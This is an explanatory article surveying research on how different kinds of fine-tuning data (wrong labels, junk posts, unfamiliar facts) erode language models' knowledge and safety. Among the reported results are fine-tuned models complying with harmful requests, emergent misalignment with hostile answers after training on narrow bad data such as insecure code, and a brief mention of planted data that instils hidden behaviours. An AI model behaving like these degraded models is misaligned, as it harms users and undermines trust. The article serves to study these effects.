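# Which Kinds of Fine-Tuning Data Erode a Language Model's Values and Capabilities

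## What fine-tuning changes and how the losses are counted

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller and more specialised dataset. A publisher might fine-tune a general model on legal questions, or a shop on its past replies to customers. The model usually improves at the new task, but it can get worse at recalling facts, doing arithmetic, writing in languages other than English, refusing to help with a fraud, or behaving decently in conversations unrelated to the new data. What gets worse, and by how much, depends a good deal on what the dataset contains.

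Fine-tuning has become easy. A company that wanted its own version of a model used to need hardware and a team to run it. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service that reduces the work to a few lines of code. In its *Tinker* announcement of December 2025, the company opened the service to everyone and added a model with a trillion weights. The side effects of fine-tuning also appear in commercial use. Lorica's *What I learned from companies training their own models* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters, the information company, began with simple fine-tuning and got models that were better at the targeted tasks and worse at others.

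### Where abilities and conduct come from

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining sets the weights by making the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and skill. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published every stage of one model family. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and another 50 to 100 billion to teach the models to handle long documents. For the larger model, with 32 billion weights, these stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and all later training took about nine days.

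The training that follows pretraining is mostly alignment training. A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer instead. They hired about 40 contractors to write good responses and trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings and used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-3 to score well with that model. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

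Alignment training is itself a kind of fine-tuning, and it had side effects from the start. The models that Ouyang and colleagues aligned did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, a loss they called an "alignment tax". Mixing some of the pretraining objective back in recovered much of the lost performance.

Users then fine-tune the aligned model, most commonly with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce the responses in a set of prompt and response pairs. This is the same training operation as the demonstration stage of alignment, and it updates the same weights. Nothing marks the weights that store aligned behavior or protects them from change.

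### The loss, and the weights that every task shares

For N pairs, each with a prompt $x_i$ and a target response $y_i$, SFT adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make this quantity small:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The fine-tuning loss is minus the mean log probability of the target response. The log probability of a whole response is the sum over its tokens, each predicted from the prompt and the tokens before it. A target token to which the model gives probability 0.2 adds 1.61 to the loss, one with probability 0.8 adds 0.22, and one with probability 1 adds nothing. Prompt tokens are not included in the loss, so the model isn't trained to produce them. The loss also doesn't measure performance on anything outside the dataset. If the dataset contains only insurance queries, a weight change that improves the model's predictions on them lowers the loss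 even if it ruins the model's Korean.

Training proceeds in small steps. Each one computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss changes, and moves all the weights slightly downhill. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, work out what one such step does to a prediction that was not in the batch. Call the trained example $u$ and the other prediction $o$. To a first approximation, the change in the log probability of $o$ is

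$$\Delta(o,u) \approx \eta \,\langle \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(o),\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(u)\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The angle brackets multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the results. If the two predictions want the same weights moved the same way, learning $u$ helps $o$. If they pull in opposite directions, learning $u$ damages $o$. Only when the sum comes to zero does the step leave $o$ alone, and with billions of shared weights there is no reason to expect that.

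The size of the push depends on how far the target departs from what the model would have said. Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 0.90 as the first word of an answer and "Yes" 0.05, and the dataset demands "Yes". At the output, the step pushes "Yes" up with strength 0.95 and "No" down with strength 0.90. Had "Yes" already stood at 0.95, the upward push would have been 0.05. Ren and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the damage builds up. In what they call collision, one or a few updates hit a confident existing prediction hard. In erosion, a great many weak conflicts add up over the whole run. (The same change of weights can also matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on its direction, which is what the Fisher information, a matrix of such sensitivities, records.)

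*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a very small mathematical model that even training on correct answers can cause forgetting if it also fits the writer's particular style.

### LoRA: training a small addition

Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing resources. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, a method that needs fewer resources and is now standard. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA leaves the roughly 16.8 million original numbers fixed and adds the product $BA$, where $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096. Training adjusts only the 131,072 numbers in $B$ and $A$, about 0.8% of the original count. The rank, here 16, is the maximum number of independent directions in which the addition can change the layer's output. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

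A model's abilities can change even when its original weights stay fixed, because the layer now computes $W_0x + BAx$ for any input $x$. The added term applies whether $x$ comes from an insurance query or a request for a poison. The method's real benefits are that it saves resources and can be reversed. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues shrank the file that each fine-tune needs from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and subtracting $BA$ restores the original model.

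### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

SFT trains a model to copy answers that somebody else has usually written, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the model's own answers. A program checks the model's answers to a prompt, and training raises the probability of those that pass. Typical checks are unit tests for code and exact matches in mathematics (*Reinforcement Learning for Large Model*, 2025). In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) write the objective as the expected reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. Data that the model being trained has just produced is called on-policy. Unlike SFT data, it contains only responses that the model already gave some probability, so it seldom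 trains the model toward a response very different from what it would already write.

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four small models on mathematics and programming with both SFT and RLVR, then measured the side effects on 15 aspects of the models' behavior. SFT moved the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, and RLVR by 1.53. Both tasks have a reliable automatic check, but many of the tasks companies fine-tune for do not, so RLVR cannot always replace SFT.

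### Forgetting, drift and "values"

Forgetting is a fall in performance on things the model could do before fine-tuning. Drift is any measured change from the original model, in behaviour or internal state, for better or worse. The distinction matters because much drift is not loss. Of the 60 combinations of model and conduct measure in Elcock and colleagues' study, 28 moved in the desirable direction after SFT, 30 moved in the undesirable direction, and two did not move. Averaging the signed changes would have hidden much of this change because gains and losses cancel out.

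To see when drift happens, researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. *Represented but misread* (2026) tracks changes across the checkpoints that the developers of the OLMo and Apertus models released after each stage of post-training. A fine-tuning run can save checkpoints much more often. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measured every ten steps how far the model's activations had moved along trait directions. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer while processing text. A trait direction points from the model's average activation under instructions that contradict a trait, such as honesty, to its average activation under instructions that embody it.

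Here, "values" means measured tendencies, such as how often a model refuses a harmful request, which side it takes on a contested question, or how often it recommends something cruel. The word implies nothing about inner experience. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures values by asking a model 50 questions on each of 11 topics, sampling five answers to each question, and having GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. It defines the model's value on a topic as the averaged probabilities of the three stances. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92%.

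By this measure, fine-tuning can easily shift a model's values without lowering its exam scores. When Bhatia and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, nearing its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15. They saw no decline on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, or on three other capability tests. These runs started from pretrained models with no alignment training, so they show how SFT sets values more than how it overwrites them.

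### Three measures

Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions that a model gets right. Chen and colleagues measure forgetting as accuracy before training minus accuracy after, averaged over tasks other than the one they trained on. The result depends on which tasks are included. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 80-billion-weight Qwen model on legal data. Relative to the original model, its score on a harder version of MMLU rose by 0.4%, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%.

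Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests to which a model gives an unsafe answer. Much of the literature uses HarmBench, a set of 400 requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) drops two of them, leaving 199 direct requests, 99 set inside a longer scenario and 100 for copyrighted text. Copyright requests therefore make up a quarter of the score, and reciting a protected text counts as much as explaining a weapon.

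Papers also differ in how they decide which answers are unsafe. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, wrote 330 requests based on uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and counted only the 5s. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) counts an answer as a successful attack if it contains none of about 30 refusal phrases such as "I cannot", so gibberish and harmless answers can count too. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) reports refusals separately because a model can comply without saying anything harmful. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and a before-and-after difference under one scoring rule is much more informative.

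The misalignment rate measures how often a model gives misaligned answers to neutral, open-ended questions. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. The coherence threshold prevents incoherent answers from being counted as misaligned. The rate is the share of coherent answers that are misaligned.

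The misalignment rate depends partly on whether incoherent answers count toward the total. Nghiem and colleagues discard them before dividing, while *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) divides by all the model's answers. Its 168 prompts, with eight answers each, produced 1,344 answers, of which 360 (26.8%) were misaligned. If a fifth of a model's answers are incoherent, a rate of 20% by the first method becomes 16% by the second. The rate also depends on whether misaligned answers on the subject of the fine-tuning data are counted. A model fine-tuned on reckless financial advice will probably give reckless advice when asked how to make a quick buck, which is a question in the usual test set. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) therefore counts a misaligned answer only if it falls outside the subject of the fine-tuning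 data.

### One invented fine-tune

Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a chat model on 5,000 polite, accurate replies to customers and tests it before and after. The figures in this example are made up.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, 1,000 exam questions | 680 right (68.0%) | 676 right (67.6%) |
| Attack success rate, 200 harmful requests | 6 unsafe (3%) | 52 unsafe (26%) |
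| Misalignment rate, 500 answers to neutral questions | 0 of 492 coherent (0%) | 1 of 490 coherent (0.2%) |

A difference of four exam questions in a thousand is well within chance, and so is one odd answer in 490. The model has kept its knowledge and is pleasant to talk to, but it now helps with about a quarter of the harmful requests, where before it helped with almost none. An insurer that only ran the exam, or only chatted with the model for an afternoon, would release it. Other datasets have different effects. A model can lose facts but still refuse harmful requests, or it can give hostile answers to neutral questions while its exam score barely changes.

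The kinds of data that researchers have compared are these:

- Wrong data pairs prompts with false answers, from mislabelled examples to bad medical advice.
- Junk data is text of poor quality that need not contain any particular error.
- Accurate but unfamiliar data is correct, but holds facts or a manner of writing that the model would not have produced itself.
- Harmless data has no harmful request or response in it, like the insurer's replies; papers usually call it benign.
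- Narrowly harmful data shows bad conduct in one confined area, such as the 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers that *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes, and can produce emergent misalignment, meaning harmful or hostile behaviour on unrelated questions.
- Planted data contains examples that someone has put there to instil a hidden behaviour or trait, sometimes one that no single example reveals.

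## Wrong labels, wrong advice and junk text

"Noisy" fine-tuning data can mean garbled prompts, false responses or junk text. The fine-tuning loss leaves out the prompt tokens, so a garbled prompt changes only what the model reads, while a false response changes what the model is trained to produce. In the best-known experiment on junk text, the data has no prompts and the model trains on every token.

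### Garbled instructions

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) took 122,806 examples from three public datasets and damaged the instructions in six ways. They deleted small grammatical words, shuffled a quarter of the words, deleted a quarter, replaced a quarter with another language model's guesses, inserted extra words, or added spelling mistakes. Shuffling, for example, could turn "Summarize the following paragraph" into "following the Summarize paragraph". They did not change the responses or any passage that an instruction referred to. They fine-tuned four pretrained models from the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on versions of the data in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the instructions were damaged.

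Garbling the training instructions had almost no effect. On normally worded MMLU questions, the smallest Qwen model scored 74.3% whether all its training instructions were clean or all were garbled, and the larger Llama model rose from 78.1% to 78.6%. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the four models' scores changed by between -0.6 and +0.2 points. The biggest improvement was on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, where the 8-billion-weight Llama rose from 63.0% with clean instructions to 66.2% with fully garbled ones. But that model scored 66.0%, 62.7% and 62.9% when only some of the instructions were garbled, so the gain looks more like instability than a benefit of garbling.

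In a further test, Alajrami and colleagues shuffled every word of every instruction in one dataset. The small Llama model trained on the shuffled instructions still scored slightly higher than the one trained on clean instructions, at 62.3% against 60.9% on BBH and 58.0% against 56.0% on GSM8K. Both gains are about one standard deviation, too small to conclude more than that shuffling did no harm. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that the noise discourages a model from relying on particular wordings. Another probable reason is that the accompanying passage and the response often make the task obvious without the instruction.

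The choice of responses made a far bigger difference. With clean instructions, the same Llama model gave true and informative answers to 60.2% of a set of trick questions after training on GPT-4's responses and to 32.8% after training on a human-written dataset, though the two datasets also differ in size and subject. Shuffling words changed these figures by at most 3.4 points. None of the four models had alignment training beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether garbled instructions would weaken an aligned model's refusals.

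### Wrong responses

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares damage to the prompt with damage to the response. The researchers trained GPT-2 (0.12 billion weights), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion) on three tasks: judging whether a review is positive or negative, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. In 20, 30 or 40% of the training examples, they either added typing errors to the prompt, added grammatical errors to it, or replaced the response with a wrong one. The wrong response was the opposite label for a review, the answer to another question, or an unrelated French sentence. They added no errors to the test data.

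| Task and model | Clean data | 40% wrong responses | 40% with typos | 40% with bad grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Reviews, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

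Reviews are scored by accuracy, and the other two tasks by word overlap with the right answer. Errors in the input barely lowered scores and sometimes coincided with a small gain. Wrong responses lowered scores by up to 37 points. Translation scores fell only a little, perhaps because unrelated French sentences have nothing in common for the model to learn, whereas flipped labels all follow the same reversed rule. The question-answering results don't fit that explanation well, since those wrong answers were random too.

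These numbers are less reliable than they look. Repeating the Llama-2 review run at 40% flipped labels with three other random seeds, which determine details such as the order of the examples, gave accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The first run was undamaged, while the last scored well below the 50% expected from guessing. Results also depend on which labels are flipped. GPT-2 fell from 91.3% to 75.5% when the flipped examples were those with the most influence on the model, but only to 82.3% when they were picked at random. An accidental 40% error rate in a real dataset might therefore do less harm than the headline figures suggest, or it might severely damage the model.

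The researchers also measured changes inside the models with a similarity score that compares how two models arrange the same inputs, where 1 means the same arrangement. Two models trained on clean data with different seeds scored at least 0.89, while models trained on noisy data scored between 0.11 and 0.42 against clean ones. The early layers stayed similar, and the differences grew in the later layers, which hold most of the information needed for the task. Attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words, still ranked those words in nearly the same order. The internal arrangement shifted even for test examples whose predictions hadn't changed. In Qwen2's last layer, with 40% of labels flipped, similarity was 0.61 for those examples and 0.26 for examples whose predictions had changed.

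The study shows that models trained on wrong responses learn the task poorly, but it does not test whether they also lose unrelated knowledge.

Wrong responses usually do the most harm, but long reasoning that ends in a wrong answer is an exception. Many current models write out such reasoning before they answer, and developers usually discard training examples whose final answer is wrong. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is necessary. They had a model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, then trained separate models on the 22,222 correct solutions and the 25,778 incorrect ones. The models trained only on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the mathematics accuracy of those trained on correct solutions. On general, scientific and coding tests, the two groups differed by about one point on average.

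The likely reason is that most of an incorrect solution is correct. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), two judge models examined samples of 10,000 wrong solutions and rated the intermediate steps as right or mostly right in 91% and 82% of cases. A wrong final number is only a few tokens at the end of perhaps thousands, so the rest of the loss still trains the model on sound working. A flipped review label is the entire response, so all of the loss trains the model to give the wrong answer.

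Filtering out incorrect solutions can even lower a model's performance. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered solutions scored 50.0% on a competition mathematics exam, while one trained on only the 421 correct solutions scored 43.3%. The filter mainly removed long attempts at hard problems, and the two models differed in how much data they were trained on as well as in whether it was correct.

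Correct solutions can still teach a model more than wrong ones. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested three models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must combine given numbers to hit a target. The models scored 34 to 38% after training on correct solutions and 16 to 21% after training on wrong ones. On competition mathematics, however, a small model learned more from a stronger model's wrong solutions than from correct solutions written by people, whose style was further from the small model's own.

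### How much wrong advice is too much

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) tested what share of errors a company could tolerate in data used to fine-tune GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each fine-tuning run used 6,000 examples from one field (coding, finance, health or law), of which 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% were correct. The rest were either obviously wrong or, except in coding, subtly wrong. When only 10% of the examples were correct, the models gave very bad advice. One trained on obvious errors recommended pouring water on a pan of burning oil, and one trained on subtle errors described municipal bonds as essentially free of risk.

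The paper contradicts itself about the lower doses. In the abstract, Jian Ouyang and colleagues write that 10 to 25% incorrect data will "dramatically degrade domain performance", and in the conclusion they warn of deterioration by an order of magnitude. In the results section they call the effects of the same doses insignificant and put the turning point at about 50%. Their appendix contains enough detail to settle the matter. The table below gives the share of answers, out of about 100 test questions per subject, that a judge model rated poor or dangerous. (For subtle errors in finance and health the appendix counts only about 50 answers.)

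| Training data | 10% wrong | 25% wrong | 50% wrong | 75% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, obvious errors | 3% | 5% | 10% | 29% | 49% |
| Finance, obvious | 0% | 0% | 10% | 58% | 85% |
| Finance, subtle | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 67% |
| Health, obvious | 0% | 0% | 9% | 56% | 77% |
| Health, subtle | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22% | 84% |
| Law, obvious | 0% | 1% | 8% | 41% | 90% |
| Law, subtle | 1% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 85% |

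GPT-4o without any fine-tuning had 4% poor or dangerous answers in coding and none in the other subjects. The results section is therefore right and the abstract is wrong, at least about bad answers. With 10 or 25% wrong data the models were about as safe as the original. At 50% up to a tenth of their answers were bad, and the steep rise came between 50 and 75% for obvious errors and mostly above 75% for subtle ones. A count of zero in 100 answers can't rule out a true rate of 2 or 3%, which would matter in a medical service, but it does rule out anything dramatic. (The appendix also has a column headed "Alignment %" that reads 0 for many of the models with no bad answers at all. This seems to be a spreadsheet error, and a hurried reader could take it for total failure.)

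The judge's top grades give the abstract's claim some support. In finance, the judge rated 89% of the original GPT-4o's answers excellent, but only about 16% after fine-tuning with 10% obvious errors. In law, the share fell from 78% to 9%. But in both subjects the share of excellent answers was much the same with 10% wrong data as with 50%, so errors are probably not the main cause of the drop. Fine-tuning on these particular examples, right or wrong, may have taught the model to write plainer answers. Testing this would require a model fine-tuned on entirely correct data, which Ouyang and colleagues didn't train. The point marked "100% correct" in their graphs is GPT-4o with no fine-tuning.

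The sharp threshold may also be partly due to the testing method, which always took the models' most probable continuation. Under that setting, a model that assigns a 40% probability to bad advice would still give good advice on nearly every question, and would look unharmed until bad advice became more probable than good. Most chat services sample among likely continuations, so fewer errors in the training data might be enough to produce a visible effect there.

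Ouyang and colleagues also asked the models neutral questions, since wrong advice in one field can make a model misaligned in general. When 90% of the data was wrong, between 22.5% and 46.5% of the finance and law models' answers counted as evil on the judge's scale, and subtle errors had a worse effect than obvious ones. When 50% or less was wrong, none of their answers counted as evil. The coding models gave no such answers at any proportion of wrong data. The health figures are identical to the finance figures, presumably by mistake, so there is no usable result for health.

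Ouyang and Jin work for Invisible Technologies, which sells data services. (This Ouyang is not the one who led OpenAI's work on training GPT-3 to follow instructions.) Their abstract warns that even a little bad data ruins a model. That warning is good for the company's business, though they also published the tables that undercut it.

### Junk text

Text can also harm a model without being false. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) used continued pretraining to train four chat models on raw posts from Twitter/X, whereas the studies above used supervised fine-tuning. They then briefly instruction-tuned every model, including the originals not trained on the posts, on 5,000 examples so that it could still answer questions.

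The experiment used two definitions of junk. The first was based on engagement and counted a post as junk if it had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. The second was based on quality and counted a post as junk if GPT-4o-mini classed it as clickbait, conspiracy theory, exaggeration or empty boasting. The controls were posts it considered accurate and thoughtful. GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed with those of human annotators 76% of the time. Each set had about 1.22 million tokens, compared with trillions in ordinary pretraining, and the models trained on it three times.

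Engagement junk did more damage. The next table shows accuracy on ARC-Challenge, school science questions that the models answered with written reasoning, and on RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts scattered through a long text.

| Model | ARC: original | ARC: control posts | ARC: junk posts | RULER: original | RULER: control posts | RULER: junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
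| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 76.8 | 67.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 93.3 |

The figures in Xing and colleagues' abstract are for Llama 3, which lost 20 points on ARC. The two larger Qwen models lost between three and five. Llama 3 did better when junk was defined by quality, scoring 67.7% on ARC and 86.2% on RULER, and replacing a fifth of the junk with good posts returned its ARC score to the original level.

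Most of Llama 3's mistakes on ARC after training on engagement junk, meaning posts that were both short and popular, came from answering without writing out any reasoning. Missing reasoning accounted for 75% of its errors, compared with 30% when Xing and colleagues trained a model on short posts regardless of popularity. Short posts contain no worked reasoning to imitate, but this difference suggests that length alone doesn't explain the problem. It isn't clear why popularity would matter. The popular short posts were angrier and more negative than the controls, but they were less repetitive and had just as varied a vocabulary.

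Much of the damage from junk posts also occurs with ordinary text. When Xing and colleagues trained Llama 3 on randomly chosen Twitter posts, it scored 66.8% on ARC and 76.4% on RULER, so ordinary posts accounted for most of the loss in long-context ability. When they used the same amount of C4, a standard collection of web pages, RULER stayed at 90.3% but ARC still fell to 66.6%, so continued pretraining on normal text accounted for about half of the loss in reasoning. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered more than the choice of text. At ten times the usual rate, training on the control posts lowered RULER to 40.3%, far below the score after training on junk at the usual rate.

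The results on safety were similar. Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers to harmful requests and put the grades on a scale up to 100, where higher is more harmful. Llama 3 started at 61.4, already a high score, probably because the instruction tuning given to every model had weakened its refusals. Its score rose to 68.0 after training on the engagement controls and 88.8 after the engagement junk. Under the quality definition, it rose to 83.8 after thoughtful posts and 84.4 after junk, so both made the model's answers more harmful, and the quality of the text made almost no difference.

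The personality results attracted attention because they included a rise in psychopathy. The test scores a model on eight traits based on what it chooses to do in everyday situations. Llama 3's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on engagement junk, but it also rose to 39.7 after training on the control data. A half-and-half mixture of the two gave 29.4, lower than either alone. In the two larger Qwen models, the score after junk was about 1 or 2. A score that varies this erratically in one model and hardly changes in others is weak evidence of a lasting change in character. The reasoning and long-context losses are much better established, since all four models did worse after junk than after the control data.

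Xing and colleagues then tried to repair Llama 3 by training it on up to 50,000 instruction examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and separately on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4. Instruction tuning worked better, but the best repaired models were still worse than the original by 17.3 points on ARC, 9 on RULER and 17.4 on the harm score. Going by the losses above, they recovered roughly 3 of the 20 points lost in reasoning, 14 of 23 in long-context ability and 10 of 27 in safety.

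Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage is deeply internalised, but they tried to repair it with poorly suited data. Training on C4 had lowered an undamaged Llama 3's ARC score by more than ten points, so it was unlikely to restore that score, and general instruction examples don't specifically teach written reasoning or refusal. In another repair attempt, GPT-4o-mini pointed out the faults in the damaged model's answers and the model tried again. After six rounds, it skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model. When the damaged model had to criticise its own answers, it made more mistakes than before. The improvement with GPT-4o-mini suggests that some reasoning ability remained, but the stronger critic may have supplied some of the missing reasoning, so the result doesn't settle whether the ability had survived. Retraining the damaged model on worked solutions and refusals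 would be a fairer test, which Xing and colleagues didn't run.

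## Accurate data that costs a model knowledge and skills

Fine-tuning on error-free data can still make a model worse at things it could do before, for two reasons. The data may contain facts the model didn't learn in pretraining, and learning them can interfere with facts it already knew. Or the answers may be correct but very different from what the model would have written, so learning to reproduce them changes the model a great deal.

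### Facts the model did not know

A common conjecture is that training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, with short factual questions such as where a town is or who founded an organisation. To find out what the model knew, they asked each question ten times, each time with four different worked examples in the prompt, and recorded the most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if the right answer never came up, weakly known if it came up only in random samples, maybe known if the most probable answer was sometimes right, and highly known if the most probable answer was right every time. 36% of the facts were unknown and 24% were highly known.

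Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. When they stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned most of the known facts but only a few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown facts from the dataset made almost no difference to its performance. After 50 passes, the model had learned everything in the dataset, and it did worse on other questions when the dataset contained more unknown facts.

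They also trained on one category at a time. The table gives accuracy on facts that were not in the training data.

| Training data | Highly known facts, stopped early | Highly known facts, 50 passes | All facts, stopped early | All facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% | 98.4% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | 98.4% | 97.5% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | 95.0% | 73.5% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
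| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

After 50 training passes on unknown facts, the model answered only 56% of the questions it had previously answered reliably. Weakly known facts also did considerable harm. The maybe-known set was the best training data, apparently because training on facts a model only sometimes gets right helps it with other such facts.

A linear formula fitted the results of the mixed-data runs well. It gives accuracy as 36.9%, plus 7.3 points times the share of the dataset that is known facts the model has learned, minus 8.3 points times the share that is unknown facts it has learned. For a dataset split evenly between known and unknown facts, that gives 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% once it has learned both halves.

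Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open Qwen and Llama models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, where a hallucination means a wrong answer to a question that the model used to answer correctly. They trained on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested on other highly known facts. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93% in the first pass or two through the data, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 96%.

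Another version of the experiment also suggests that the loss comes from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the model learned the question format but just 1% of the new facts, and held-out accuracy stayed at 93%. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, which earlier research links to stored facts, the model learned 94% of the new facts and held-out accuracy fell to 78%.

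### Why new facts disturb old ones

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations. Training on unknown facts might teach a model to guess. A model might have limited room, so that new facts push out old ones. Or new facts might interfere with old facts that the model represents similarly.

To tell these apart, they taught the model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names spliced together from real ones, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds perfectly. Accuracy on held-out real facts fell by 39 points with a million spliced names, but never by more than 4 points with random codes, however many there were.

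They then made intermediate names by replacing one or two tokens of a spliced name with pieces of code and trained on 10,000 names of each type. The similarity column compares the untrained model's activations for the invented names with its activations for real cities. A value of 1 would mean that the two sets of activations point in the same direction.

| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts |
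|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Spliced name, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Spliced name, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Spliced name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their theory treats the model as a memory that pairs a vector for each subject, called its key, with an output direction for each answer. One training step on a new fact with key $k_{\text{new}}$ and answer $a$ changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject with key $k_{\text{old}}$ by

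$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\ u_a-\bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\ k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the output directions of the two answers, and $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece as an answer for Milan, because the keys for Bergadena and Milan are similar. A random code pushes just as hard toward Greece, but its key has little in common with Milan's. The model forgets the old fact when Greece overtakes Italy, so facts with a narrow lead are the most at risk. (This is a special case of the product of gradients that Ren and colleagues use to describe how one training step affects another prediction.)

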